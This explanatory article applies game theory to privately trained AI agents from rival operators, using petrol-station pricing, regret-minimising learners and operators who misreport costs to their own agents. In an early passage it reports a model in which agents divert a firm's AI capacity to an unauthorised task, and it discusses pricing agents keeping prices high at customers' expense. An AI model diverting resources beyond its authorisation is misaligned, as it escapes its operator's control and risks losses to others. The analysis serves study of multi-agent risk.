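# Can AI agents trained separately by competing operators be trusted together?

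## Agents trained apart and deployed together

An AI agent is a program that acts for someone, for instance by setting prices, placing orders or negotiating contracts, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and individuals now use such agents in markets and networks, where they interact with other people's agents. Each owner has usually trained its agent separately, so the agents first interact after they are deployed. Predicting how they will behave together takes some game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

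Suppose two petrol stations are on the same road. The owner of station A trains a pricing agent on its own sales records and sets it to maximise profit. The owner of station B does the same with different records and a different supplier. The training is private, meaning that neither owner sees the other's data, objective or finished software. Both agents then go live and reset their prices every few minutes for the same passing drivers. Each owner is an operator, the person or organisation that trains, configures or deploys an agent and whose goals the agent is meant to serve. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed into a price. B's agent is a counterpart to A's, meaning another operator's agent that it meets in deployment. The drivers are third parties, who operate neither agent but are affected by the prices.

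The example is only a little simplified. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, report that AI tools help American businesses set prices by predicting how customers might respond. Buyers can delegate to agents too. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a sale in which a seller's agent and a buyer's agent each follow their own side's limits and use their own estimate of the product's worth.

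Trust in separately trained agents involves three questions: does each agent serve its own operator, can rival operators rely on it (for example, to keep to an arrangement), and are outsiders safe from what the agents do together?

At the petrol stations, the answers can easily differ. If A's agent undercuts B every morning because that earns A the most, A's owner has a faithful agent and drivers get cheap petrol, but B's owner cannot rely on A's agent at all. If both agents always hold a high price, both owners do well and each can count on the other's agent, but drivers pay more. If A's agent has learned to increase litres sold, which its owner happens to track, by selling below cost, drivers get cheap petrol but A's owner loses money.

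An agent that fails its owner can also harm others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which agents divert some of a firm's AI capacity to an unauthorised task. The more they divert, the more likely a loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. An investor in one firm may not take into account the damage to other firms.

Some evidence supports the example of the high price. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. A 2020 working paper by Assad found that margins rose 28% where both of two stations adopted it and did not change where only one did. The researchers had to infer adoption from breaks in each station's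 pricing pattern. The finding also does not establish that rival stations trained their software separately, so it is closely related to the example but can't be counted as an instance of it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other players' strategies. Strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

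The prisoner's dilemma shows how an equilibrium can be Pareto-inefficient. In the petrol version, cooperating means holding the price and defecting means undercutting. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A undercuts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds, A gets 4 by undercutting and 3 by holding. If B undercuts, A gets 1 by undercutting and 0 by holding. Undercutting is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both undercut and get 1. Both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held, but a station that holds alone gets 0.

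Neither agent malfunctioned, since each did the best it could for its owner given the other's choice. A more obedient or more capable agent would have reached the same outcome. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes. An aligned agent here is one that acts on the values and preferences of whoever it acts for. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) likewise concludes that aligning each agent in isolation does not guarantee that a whole population of agents is aligned.

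Faithful agents can also fail to agree when both are trying to be fair, as happens in one case in Xie's model. In an example with invented numbers, a seller can supply a product for 40, and both agents are told to split the gains from trade equally. The seller's agent estimates that the product is worth 100 to the buyer, so it asks for 70. The buyer's agent, which knows more about the buyer's circumstances, values the product at 80 and will pay no more than 60. They make no sale, although by the buyer's estimate any price between 40 and 80 would have left both sides better off.

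*Mixed Motive Settings*, a Cooperative AI Foundation teaching text on situations where interests partly overlap and partly conflict, notes that AI agents could be friendlier than the selfish players in game theory. But it adds that operators have clear financial reasons to want agents that are strategic and hard to exploit. In the table, for example, an agent that always holds its price earns 0 against one that undercuts it, so its owner will probably replace it.

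### Playing again, and committing first

Petrol stations compete day after day, so their pricing is a repeated game, in which the same players face the same payoffs each round and can base their choices on earlier rounds. Suppose each agent holds its price until the other undercuts, and then undercuts forever. An agent that undercuts first gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 on every later day (1 instead of 3). If d is the probability that each day is followed by another, the expected number of later days is d/(1 − d). Holding is therefore at least as good as undercutting when 2d/(1 − d) is at least 1, which means d is at least one third. Mutual cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium. If both sides know which day is the last, however, both undercut on that day because no later day remains on which to be punished. The same reasoning then leads them to undercut on the day before, and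 so on back to the start.

But undercutting every day is still an equilibrium, since holding alone earns nothing. There are many other equilibria. For example, A could undercut every second day while B holds every day, so that A averages 3.5 and B averages 1.5. B earns little this way, but more than the 1 it would get from a permanent price war, so the threat of such a war can keep both to the pattern if both expect to go on long enough. Results known as folk theorems generalise this by showing that, when players are patient enough, an equilibrium can sustain almost any average payoffs that are possible in the game and give each player more than it could secure if the others played to minimise its payoff.

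This abundance of equilibria is itself a problem for privately trained agents. A's agent may come from a training run in which undercutting every second day was normal, and B's from one in which any undercutting brought permanent retaliation. Each policy belongs to a valid equilibrium, but if the two agents are deployed together, a price war starts no later than the second time A's agent undercuts.

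Unlike in the games so far, one player in a Stackelberg game, the leader, publicly commits to a strategy first, and the other then plays its best response. The leader's Stackelberg value is the payoff it gets from the best strategy it can commit to. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, note that this value is at least as high as the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the same game, and often higher.

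In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader gains nothing by committing, because the follower undercuts regardless. With other payoffs, the leader can gain a lot. Suppose A leads and B is a small station that earns 1 when it does the same as A and 0 otherwise. A earns 3 if it alone undercuts, 2 if both hold, 1 if both undercut and 0 if only B undercuts. Without commitment, A always does better by undercutting, B matches it, and A gets 1. If A can commit to holding, B holds too and A gets 2. A does better still by committing to toss a coin to decide whether to hold or undercut. B is then indifferent, and if it holds, A averages 2.5. The usual definition of the leader's best commitment, given in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025), assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. A can get almost as much without this assumption by tilting the coin very slightly towards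 holding, which gives B a strict reason to hold.

An agent with a policy that its operator will not change is a commitment of this kind. But a commitment only works on a follower that knows about it, and private training hides the policy. The follower has to infer the policy from the agent's behaviour, so much depends on how the follower learns.

### Training against a fixed world

Developers usually optimise an agent against past data, or against a simulator or test that does not change in response to the agent's behaviour. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, observed that such systems often treat opponents as noise or assume that there are none. The failures he classified can occur without malice. Akbir, in *Why multi-agent safety is important*, compares the agent to a child who gets wet in a playground and must work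 out whether the cause is rain, which will not change, or another child with a water gun, who can be reasoned with.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) turn this worry into a general argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They begin with three restaurant-booking agents that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems then overbook in response, and pricing algorithms adjust to the apparent demand. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, even though every system met its objective.

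They trace the problem to standard training, which treats the world as a process whose rules do not depend on the agent's policy. After deployment, people, institutions and other agents notice the policy and adapt to it, so the agent faces a different world from the one in its data. They call the difference between its performance on historical data and its performance once others have responded the train-test-deploy gap. They also make the stronger claim that optimisation can be "self-undermining", meaning that a change to the policy that improves its score in training makes it do worse in use.

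The effect of a policy change on deployed performance is the sum of a direct effect, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed, and an indirect effect through their responses. Suppose A's agent has learned from old data that B takes a day to match price cuts, so each extra cent off the pump price looks worth 100 euros a day. B's agent then adapts and matches cuts within minutes. If that response costs A 60 euros a day for each extra cent, deeper cuts are still profitable, but they earn 40 euros per cent instead of 100. If it costs A 130 euros, each extra cent loses 30 euros a day, even though it looks profitable on the old data.

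The result holds only when others respond strongly and their response harms the agent's operator. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the second fails in a case that Trivedi and colleagues themselves cite, in which pricing algorithms learn to charge more than competition would allow. When A's agent raises its price and B's agent follows, A benefits. A's agent does better in use than its training data suggested, and the drivers bear the loss. Adaptation by others is therefore a reason to distrust test scores from a fixed world, but the operator is not always the one who loses.

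Fixed-world training is also safer in some games than in others. Hammond and colleagues point out that in a two-player game where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A developer can therefore prepare a two-player poker program without seeing its future opponents. Petrol stations have no such guarantee because their interests partly overlap.

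Trivedi and colleagues think an operator can't simply predict how others will respond and train for that. A large deployment creates situations that no past data contain, people react to the predictions themselves, and possible behaviours combine in too many ways to manage. If a rival is also modelling the agent, the operator has to stop adding levels of each modelling the other at some point, and the last level treats the rival as fixed again. These are good reasons to doubt perfect prediction but weaker reasons to doubt rough prediction. An owner who had tried A's agent against a simulated rival that matches cuts in ten minutes would have spotted the 30-euro loss before opening day.

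### Rivalry as the drivers' protection

Mutual undercutting, treated above as the bad outcome, is bad for the stations but good for the drivers. Moving from 1 each to 3 each is a Pareto improvement only if the table leaves out the drivers, who are worse off when the stations stop undercutting each other. Economists have long relied on this failure of sellers to cooperate, and Hammond and colleagues accept that efficiency in markets comes from competition. By this standard, two agents that rival operators cannot trust may be the best outcome for their customers.

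A broader version of the argument is that competition will also improve agents' behaviour, because users and regulators will drop those that behave badly. Trivedi and colleagues reply that selection favours cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings between identifiable partners who can build reputations and punish cheats. Agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and an operator can retrain one or redeploy it under another name. That seems right for one-off dealings between strangers. But two petrol stations on the same road meet all of these conditions, and they may well cooperate by keeping prices high.

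Agents can also compete too aggressively. In the simulated markets of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms run by standard language models competed more aggressively when they could see more of their rivals' prices, which sped up a race to the bottom. In the repeated game, visible prices let each station catch the other undercutting and so keep prices high. The same information pushed prices in opposite directions, depending on the policies the agents started with.

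## What separately trained learners settle into

Repeated play has so many equilibria that the two petrol station owners can't predict from the payoffs alone where their agents will end up. The outcome also depends on how the agents learn. Many learning algorithms try prices, record the profits and shift towards the prices that did well, without modelling the rival. Theorists classify these algorithms by regret, which is how much more a learner would have earned if it had changed its past actions in a specified way. The choice of which changes to count matters a great deal for prices.

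### External and swap regret

Let pₜ be the price that A's agent chose on day t, qₜ the price that B's agent chose, and u(p, q) A's profit from charging p when B charges q. External regret compares what A earned over the whole period with what the best single price would have earned:

external regret = max over prices p of Σₜ [u(p, qₜ) − u(pₜ, qₜ)]

Swap regret allows a different replacement for each price that A used. If φ is a rule that turns each price into some price, possibly the same one, then:

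swap regret = max over rules φ of Σₜ [u(φ(pₜ), qₜ) − u(pₜ, qₜ)]

A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per day goes to zero over time. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because φ may turn every price into the same one. A learner with no swap regret therefore also has no external regret.

Suppose two stations each add a margin of 1, 2, 3 or 4 cents a litre. Drivers buy 1,000 litres a day from the cheaper station, or 500 from each if the prices are equal. For five days both add 2 cents, and for another five both add 4. The table shows what station A earned in euros and what it would have earned with other margins.

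| A's margin | Days when B adds 2 | Days when B adds 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As played: 2, then 4 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Always 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Always 2 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Always 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 in place of 4, 2 unchanged | 50 | 150 | 200 |

A could not have earned more by using a single margin throughout, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 50 euros, because it could have undercut B on the expensive days and matched it on the cheap ones. Both figures rely on the fixed-world assumption that B's prices would have stayed the same. The 200 euros do too, since they assume that B's agent would have kept adding 4 cents after A undercut it.

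### What the two guarantees permit

If neither learner has external regret in the long run, the record of their joint play (the share of days on which each pair of prices occurred) approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of prices from that record and privately recommends one to each station. The record is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither station, deciding before it hears its recommendation, would gain on average by charging some fixed price instead. It is a correlated equilibrium if neither would gain on average by deviating even after hearing its recommendation. If neither learner has swap regret in the long run, the record approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

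If the ten-day pattern continued, it would be a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium, because a station that hears "4 cents" can infer that the other has heard the same, and would do better to charge 3.

The pattern gives each station 15 euros a day, but neither can earn more than 10 in any correlated equilibrium of this market. That limit follows from a result in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies markets where the cheapest seller takes all the demand. In a correlated equilibrium between two sellers with equal costs, each earns at most the margin of a single price step on the whole market, which here is 1 cent on 1,000 litres. Sellers can earn far more in a coarse correlated equilibrium. As long as demand doesn't rise with price, at least one such equilibrium gives each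 seller 1/(4e²) of a monopolist's profit, or about 3%. In the paper's numerical tests, the best one gave each seller about 37%, although this share fell exponentially as the number of sellers grew.

Whether drivers are protected therefore depends on a technical property of software that neither owner shows to the other. If only one of two stations uses the stricter kind of learner, the kind with no swap regret, prices can stay high, as Maiti and colleagues show with a constructed case. With three or more sellers, two such learners are enough to bring prices down.

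*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, some pair of no-external-regret algorithms converges to it. The algorithms follow a schedule that leads to the chosen equilibrium, and switch to ordinary no-regret learning if the other side departs from the schedule too often. Each algorithm therefore keeps its no-regret guarantee against any opponent. So an owner who learns only that both agents have no external regret can rule out very little. Average prices can also settle while daily prices keep changing. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which averages converge although play from one round to the next cycles or is chaotic.

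### Learning without the other side's payoffs

Nash equilibrium would be a sharper prediction, but private training is an obstacle to reaching it. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) defines a learning process as uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. Private training is at least this restrictive. A's agent can see the price on B's roadside sign, but not B's costs or objective, or the probabilities with which B's policy chooses among prices.

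Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled process is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, even if the game has only one. Their theorem covers processes that run smoothly in continuous time, without randomness, and respond only to the current strategies. A process counts as convergent only if it reaches the equilibrium from every starting point and is pulled back to it after any small disturbance, in every game of a family that includes all slight variations of one particular game. The result does not require players to be rational, or even to try to increase their payoffs.

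One of their examples has three players, who could be shops that each choose one of two days for a sale. Shop 1 gains if its day differs from shop 2's, shop 2 if its day differs from shop 3's, and shop 3 if its day differs from shop 1's. In the only Nash equilibrium, each shop chooses by tossing a fair coin. Shop 1's coin must be fair to leave shop 3 indifferent between the days, so shop 1's equilibrium odds depend on shop 3's payoffs.

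Suppose shop 1 drifts to choosing the first day 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%. If shop 3 had slightly different payoffs, 52% would be shop 1's equilibrium rate, and a process that converges in that game must leave shop 1 where it is. Shop 1's adjustments can't depend on shop 3's payoffs, so it makes no correction in the original game either. The same is true of the other two shops. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small disturbances must then grow.

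The theorem rules out a guarantee for all games, but uncoupled learners can reach Nash equilibrium in some easier ones, such as two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and games like the prisoner's dilemma, where undercutting is best whatever the rival does. They can also reach correlated equilibria in general. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that random experimentation lets players who remember the last two periods reach a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. No rule from a simpler class manages this in every such game, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players, one does so in all but an exponentially small fraction of them.

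Publishing the operators' payoffs would not always make learning converge to a Nash equilibrium, according to *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023). The paper's theorem does not require learning to be uncoupled. It covers any continuous, deterministic rule that moves the players from one pair of strategies to the next and keeps them at a Nash equilibrium once they reach one. Convergence here means that some continuous measure of distance from equilibrium falls at every step outside the equilibria and has a single value on each connected set of them. The paper gives a two-player game with three actions each for which no such rule converges. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, whereas the space of all strategy pairs has no hole. A rule could carry the whole space steadily into the loop only if the two had the same topology.

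Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this second theorem needs both the strict definition of convergence and a game with exact coincidences in its payoffs, which almost no game has. In games without such coincidences, a trivial rule works, which is to pick one Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it. But somebody first has to compute that equilibrium, for which no efficient method is known, and both players have to choose the same one. Two operators who train in private can't do this, because neither has the other's payoffs. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that computation is the real obstacle. Milionis and colleagues (2023) extend the theorem to approximate equilibria in a non-negligible set of games, but this version needs the stronger assumption that play stops at every approximate equilibrium. For privately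 trained agents, Hart and Mas-Colell's result seems the more relevant of the two, since it applies to small variations of an ordinary game and its main condition is that payoffs are private.

### When today's price changes tomorrow's market

So far the stations have played the same game every day. In practice, a station may lose some regular customers in a price war and start the next day with fewer. Games in which actions change the state of the world are called stochastic games. They are the usual setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward over time.

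D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find that two standard algorithms of this kind approach what they call a Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium when each player runs its own. This is a probability distribution over states and joint policies. Each player sees the state, but not the joint policy drawn or the action it recommends. The distribution is an equilibrium if, in every state that occurs, no player gains by taking some fixed action now instead of the recommended one, with all players following the drawn policies from then on. With only one state, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium.

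These algorithms can work with private training. In one, each player observes the state, everyone's actions and its own payoff, but not the others' payoffs, policies or learning rules. In the other, each player observes only the state, its own action and its own payoff. For the second algorithm, D'Andrea and Light prove that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of training episodes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many episodes. Their proofs cover finite games in which the learner keeps a separate entry for every state, so they don't apply to agents built on large neural networks.

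This generality makes the prediction loose. In the paper's example, two players can each pay for an investment that makes a good state more likely. In the bad state, investing is a player's best choice only if the other invests less than half the time. The standard equilibrium notion allows three outcomes in the bad state: only the first player invests, only the second does, or each invests half the time. The weaker notion allows a region of outcomes, including one in which each invests a third of the time on average.

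### Convergence is not fairness

If only one player invests, both enjoy the good state, including the one who didn't invest. The game of chicken has the same structure, and the petrol stations are playing it if a price war is worse for them than losing customers to a cheaper rival. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B holds | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A undercuts** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

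There are two equilibria without randomisation. In one, A undercuts and earns 4 while B holds and earns 1. In the other, the roles are reversed. Neither agent has external or swap regret in either equilibrium, since the station that earns 1 would earn 0 if it also undercut. In the first equilibrium, B's owner could audit its agent and find that it learned perfectly, even though B earns a quarter of A's profit.

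Starting conditions can decide which station gets the 4. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B undercut. Undercutting earns A 1 − 2b more than holding, and earns B 1 − 2a more. Suppose each agent changes its probability in proportion to that gain. If A starts at 60% and B at 50%, B does better by holding, so b falls. That makes undercutting more profitable for A, so a rises until A undercuts every day. With equal learning speeds, the gap between a and b always widens, so the station that starts out more likely to undercut gets the 4.

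When one learner is faster, who benefits depends on where they start. If both start at 60% and A learns four times as fast, A backs down first and B gets the 4. If both start at 40%, A is first to exploit the other's caution and gets the 4. Simulations by Maiti and colleagues show that learning speed also matters in a pricing game. One seller had no costs and its rival's costs equaled the highest allowed price, 1, so the first seller could have charged close to 1. When both used the same no-swap-regret learner, the most common price was about 0.8. The price fell further when the first seller learned faster and rose when its rival did.

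Chicken has a fairer outcome. If both agents see the same coin toss each morning and let it decide who yields, each averages 2.5 and neither gains by disobeying it. This is a correlated equilibrium, so by Brown and colleagues' theorem some pair of no-regret algorithms converges to it. But a pair built to do this must share a schedule, and owners who train their agents separately have no occasion to agree on one.

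### Seven pricing learners in one market

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested how often real algorithms end up at the high prices that theory permits. It paired each of seven standard learners, none of them a language model, with every other and with itself, which made 28 markets. In each market, two sellers with a unit cost of 0.10 chose among 21 prices up to 0.36, and the seller with the lower price sold all 1,000 units. Each market was run ten times, for 10 million periods each time.

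Prices ended in the competitive region, at most two steps above cost, in 25 of the 28 markets. The main exception was UCB, an algorithm that picks the price with the best average profit so far plus a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 became competitive. When UCB competed against itself, prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest price. The other two exceptions involved PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, once against UCB and once against a learner that sets its best price against a running forecast of its rival's.

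The type of regret explains part of this. Two of the seven learners minimise swap regret, so in theory prices must fall when they meet each other or themselves. Exp3 minimises only external regret, which does not guarantee that prices fall, yet all seven of its markets became competitive. The high-price equilibria exist, but Exp3 did not reach them. UCB's guarantee holds when each price has a fixed distribution of profits, and a rival that is also learning breaks that condition. The two UCB sellers were not near any equilibrium of the one-period game. The gains that each could have made by best responding to the other's prices totalled 217 units of profit per period, compared with the 260 a monopolist would earn. A regulator would therefore learn little from "no-regret" on a product sheet without knowing the kind of regret and the conditions under which the guarantee holds.

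This is encouraging for drivers, within limits. The sellers had identical costs and goods, and a small price cut won the entire market, so undercutting was unusually tempting. Bichler and colleagues also found that language-model agents can keep prices high in the same market, depending on how their operators set them up.

The other limit is how long markets take to settle. Some of the learners used the rival's posted price to work out what every possible price would have earned. Markets with two of these settled within 10,000 periods, or about five weeks if the stations reprice every five minutes. Bandit learners learn only from the profit on the price they chose. Markets made up only of bandit and reinforcement learners needed a median of about 600,000 periods, or nearly six years at the same pace. In that time a station's costs, competitors and software are all likely to change, so the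 market might never reach the competitive outcome.

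## How operators choose what their agents optimise

So far each station's agent has optimised for its owner's real profit. But the agent's only information about its owner's costs is what the owner enters, and an owner can sometimes earn more by entering the wrong figures.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, model this choice as a game between operators, which they call the meta-game. It has four steps:

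1. Each operator i has a true type sᵢ, such as its production cost, which it keeps private.
2. It enters a report rᵢ, which may differ from sᵢ, into its own learning agent.
3. The agents play the same game for T rounds. In round t they take actions aᵗ, and agent i tries to maximise uᵢ(rᵢ, aᵗ), the payoff its operator would get if the report were true.
4. Operator i receives its real average payoff, Uᵢ = (1/T) Σₜ uᵢ(sᵢ, aᵗ).

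The learning algorithms are fixed in this model. In practice an operator could choose the algorithm too, perhaps one designed to exploit a rival that learns.

A meta-game is manipulation-free if truthful reporting by every operator is a Nash equilibrium, so that no operator gains by being the only one to misreport. Not every meta-game meets this condition. Although a no-regret agent already responds well to the rival's actual play, its operator can sometimes gain by giving it false figures, because the rival's agent learns from what the first agent does and so plays differently when the report changes.

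### Two suppliers that understate their costs

Suppose two wholesalers supply petrol to a town, and their agents choose the quantities q₁ and q₂. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, and each unit costs a wholesaler 1/2. In this linear form of Cournot competition, the average play of any two no-regret agents converges to the only Nash equilibrium of the game with the costs that the wholesalers report to their agents.

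If the wholesalers report costs of x₁ and x₂, agent 1's best response to q₂ is (1 − x₁ − q₂)/2, and agent 2's best response has the same form. Solving the two equations gives:

q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

price = (1 + x₁ + x₂)/3

With truthful reports, each wholesaler sells 1/6 at a price of 2/3. The margin is 1/6, so each earns 1/36.

Suppose that only wholesaler 1 considers misreporting. Its real profit is its quantity times the real margin, or x₁(3/2 − 2x₁)/9, which is highest when x₁ is 3/8. Agent 1 then sells 1/4, agent 2 cuts back to 1/8, and the price falls to 5/8. Wholesaler 1's margin shrinks to 1/8, but it sells half as much again as before, so it earns 1/32. Its rival earns 1/64. Agent 1's extra output would have reduced wholesaler 1's profit if agent 2 had kept its output the same, so misreporting pays only because agent 2 learns to sell less.

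Wholesaler 2 can do the same. A wholesaler's best report is (2 − x)/4 when the other reports x, so both reports are best responses only when both are 2/5. Each agent then sells 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each wholesaler earns 1/50. The table shows their profits, in units of 1/900, if they can report only 1/2 or 2/5.

| | 2 reports 1/2 | 2 reports 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| **1 reports 1/2** | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
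| **1 reports 2/5** | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both wholesalers would gain from agreeing to report truthfully, or from a mediator that chose both reports, but neither can see what the other has told its agent. Their customers are better off without an agreement. Consumer surplus, which is what customers are willing to pay minus what they do pay, rises from 50 to 72 in the same units, while the wholesalers' combined profit falls from 50 to 36.

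Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in any two-firm market of this kind, equilibrium reports never lead to a higher price than truthful ones. Neither firm gains if both stay in the market, but a firm with a large cost advantage can profit by driving the other out. If the costs are 0.40 and 0.65, the lower-cost firm reports 0.30, and its agent produces so much that the other agent stops selling. The price falls from 0.683 to 0.65, and the lower-cost firm's profit rises from 0.080 to 0.0875. Such a market is manipulation-free only if truthful reports leave at least one firm with no sales, or if both firms have zero costs and so can't report lower ones.

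### Misreports that help both operators

In other games, both operators gain from misreporting. Suppose station A is large, station B is small, and B does best when it matches A. The payoffs below follow an abstract example by Kolumbus and Nisan, though B's payoffs when A undercuts are illustrative. A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds | B undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A undercuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

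If both owners report their payoffs truthfully to their agents, A's agent always undercuts, B's agent matches it, and both owners earn 2. Now suppose A's owner tells its agent that holding while B undercuts is worth 5, when it is really worth 1. Based on the reported payoffs, A's agent should do the opposite of B, while B's agent should still match A. No pair of fixed choices is stable, and average play converges to an equilibrium in which A holds half the time and B three quarters. A's real payoff then averages 3, up from 2.

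Larger exaggerations make B hold more often. B's owner can then gain by exaggerating too. It tells its agent that undercutting while A holds is worth almost 4 instead of 3, which makes A hold nearly all the time. If A's owner reports 101 and B's owner reports 3.99, A earns about 2.99 and B about 3.96. More extreme reports bring the payoffs as close to 3 and 4 as the owners like, and neither owner can then gain more than a tiny amount by changing its report. Kolumbus and Nisan call this a cooperative outcome. For drivers, it means both stations hold their prices almost every day.

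Misreporting can also leave both operators' earnings unchanged in the end. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Kolumbus and Nisan give a variant in which truthful reports earn the operators 1/5 and 1/3. Either operator can gain by misreporting while the other reports truthfully, but once both have chosen their best reports, they earn 1/5 and 1/3 again.

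### A report as a commitment

When only wholesaler 1 misreports, it earns 1/32, which is also its Stackelberg value. The false report has the same effect as committing to an output first, even though the two agents act at the same time.

Kolumbus and Nisan's first theorem generalises this. Suppose one player in a two-player game has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does, but would do better by committing to a different strategy. If that player's operator is free enough in what it reports, the game is not manipulation-free, because the operator can report payoffs that make this second strategy look dominant. Its agent then learns to play that strategy all the time, and the rival's agent learns to respond to it. The theorem also covers games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative.

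The theorem does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma between the petrol stations, where neither station gains by committing. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium there, and each station still gets a payoff of only 1.

The commitment works even though private training hides the report, because a rival's learning agent observes the resulting behaviour for long enough to adapt to it. In the wholesalers' case, adapting leaves the rival worse off.

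### Auctions run by learning agents

Misreporting can even undo a rule designed to reward honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so people bidding for themselves can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied two advertisers whose agents bid in a long series of these auctions. The agents use multiplicative weights, a no-regret algorithm that shifts probability towards the bids that would have earned most so far.

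Suppose the item is worth 1 to one advertiser and 0.5 to the other. The first advertiser's agent soon wins every auction. The losing agent then earns zero whatever it bids, so it never learns to bid 0.5 and continues to spread its bids between 0 and 0.5. In a simulation, the winner paid about 0.27 on average. An advertiser that values the item at 0.4 can therefore gain by exaggerating its value to its agent. Against a rival that values the item at 0.5, it loses every auction if it reports 0.4. If it reports 1, it wins almost every time and makes about 0.13 on each auction.

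In first-price auctions, by contrast, where winners pay their own bids, neither advertiser gains by misreporting. The advertiser with the higher value wins and pays roughly what the item is worth to the other. The proof covers agents that rarely choose a bid when another has a clearly better record, and it assumes that their average play settles down.

Misreporting can greatly reduce the auctioneer's revenue. Kolumbus and Nisan also analysed a first-price auction for two advertising slots, one worth twice as much as the other. In the equilibrium of the meta-game, one advertiser exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its value somewhat. The advertisers keep most of the total value, and the auctioneer gets 11%, compared with 31% if both advertisers report truthfully.

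Advertisers may have reason to misreport their budgets too. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) gives an example in which an advertiser with a budget of 20 tells its bidding agent that it has only 10, and then wins more searches than it would in the worst equilibrium that could follow a truthful report. *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) considers advertisers that can enter only a budget and a maximum bid, which may not be enough to express what they want. These advertisers have no truthful report to make, so they must choose both settings strategically.

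### Managers rewarded for sales

Economists call the same manoeuvre in companies strategic delegation. *Sales or Profits* (Brady, 2025) traces the idea to work from the 1980s, including a 1985 article by John Vickers. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) considers two firms whose owners care only about profit but can give their managers a different goal. Each manager maximises α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue, where each firm's owner chooses α.

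Since profit is revenue minus cost, this is the same as maximising revenue minus α times cost. A manager with an α below 1 so acts as if costs were lower than they are. In the wholesalers' market, Fershtman and Judd's formulas give an α of 4/5. Both managers treat a cost of 1/2 as 2/5, the price is 3/5, and each firm earns 1/50, the same as in Kolumbus and Nisan's meta-game.

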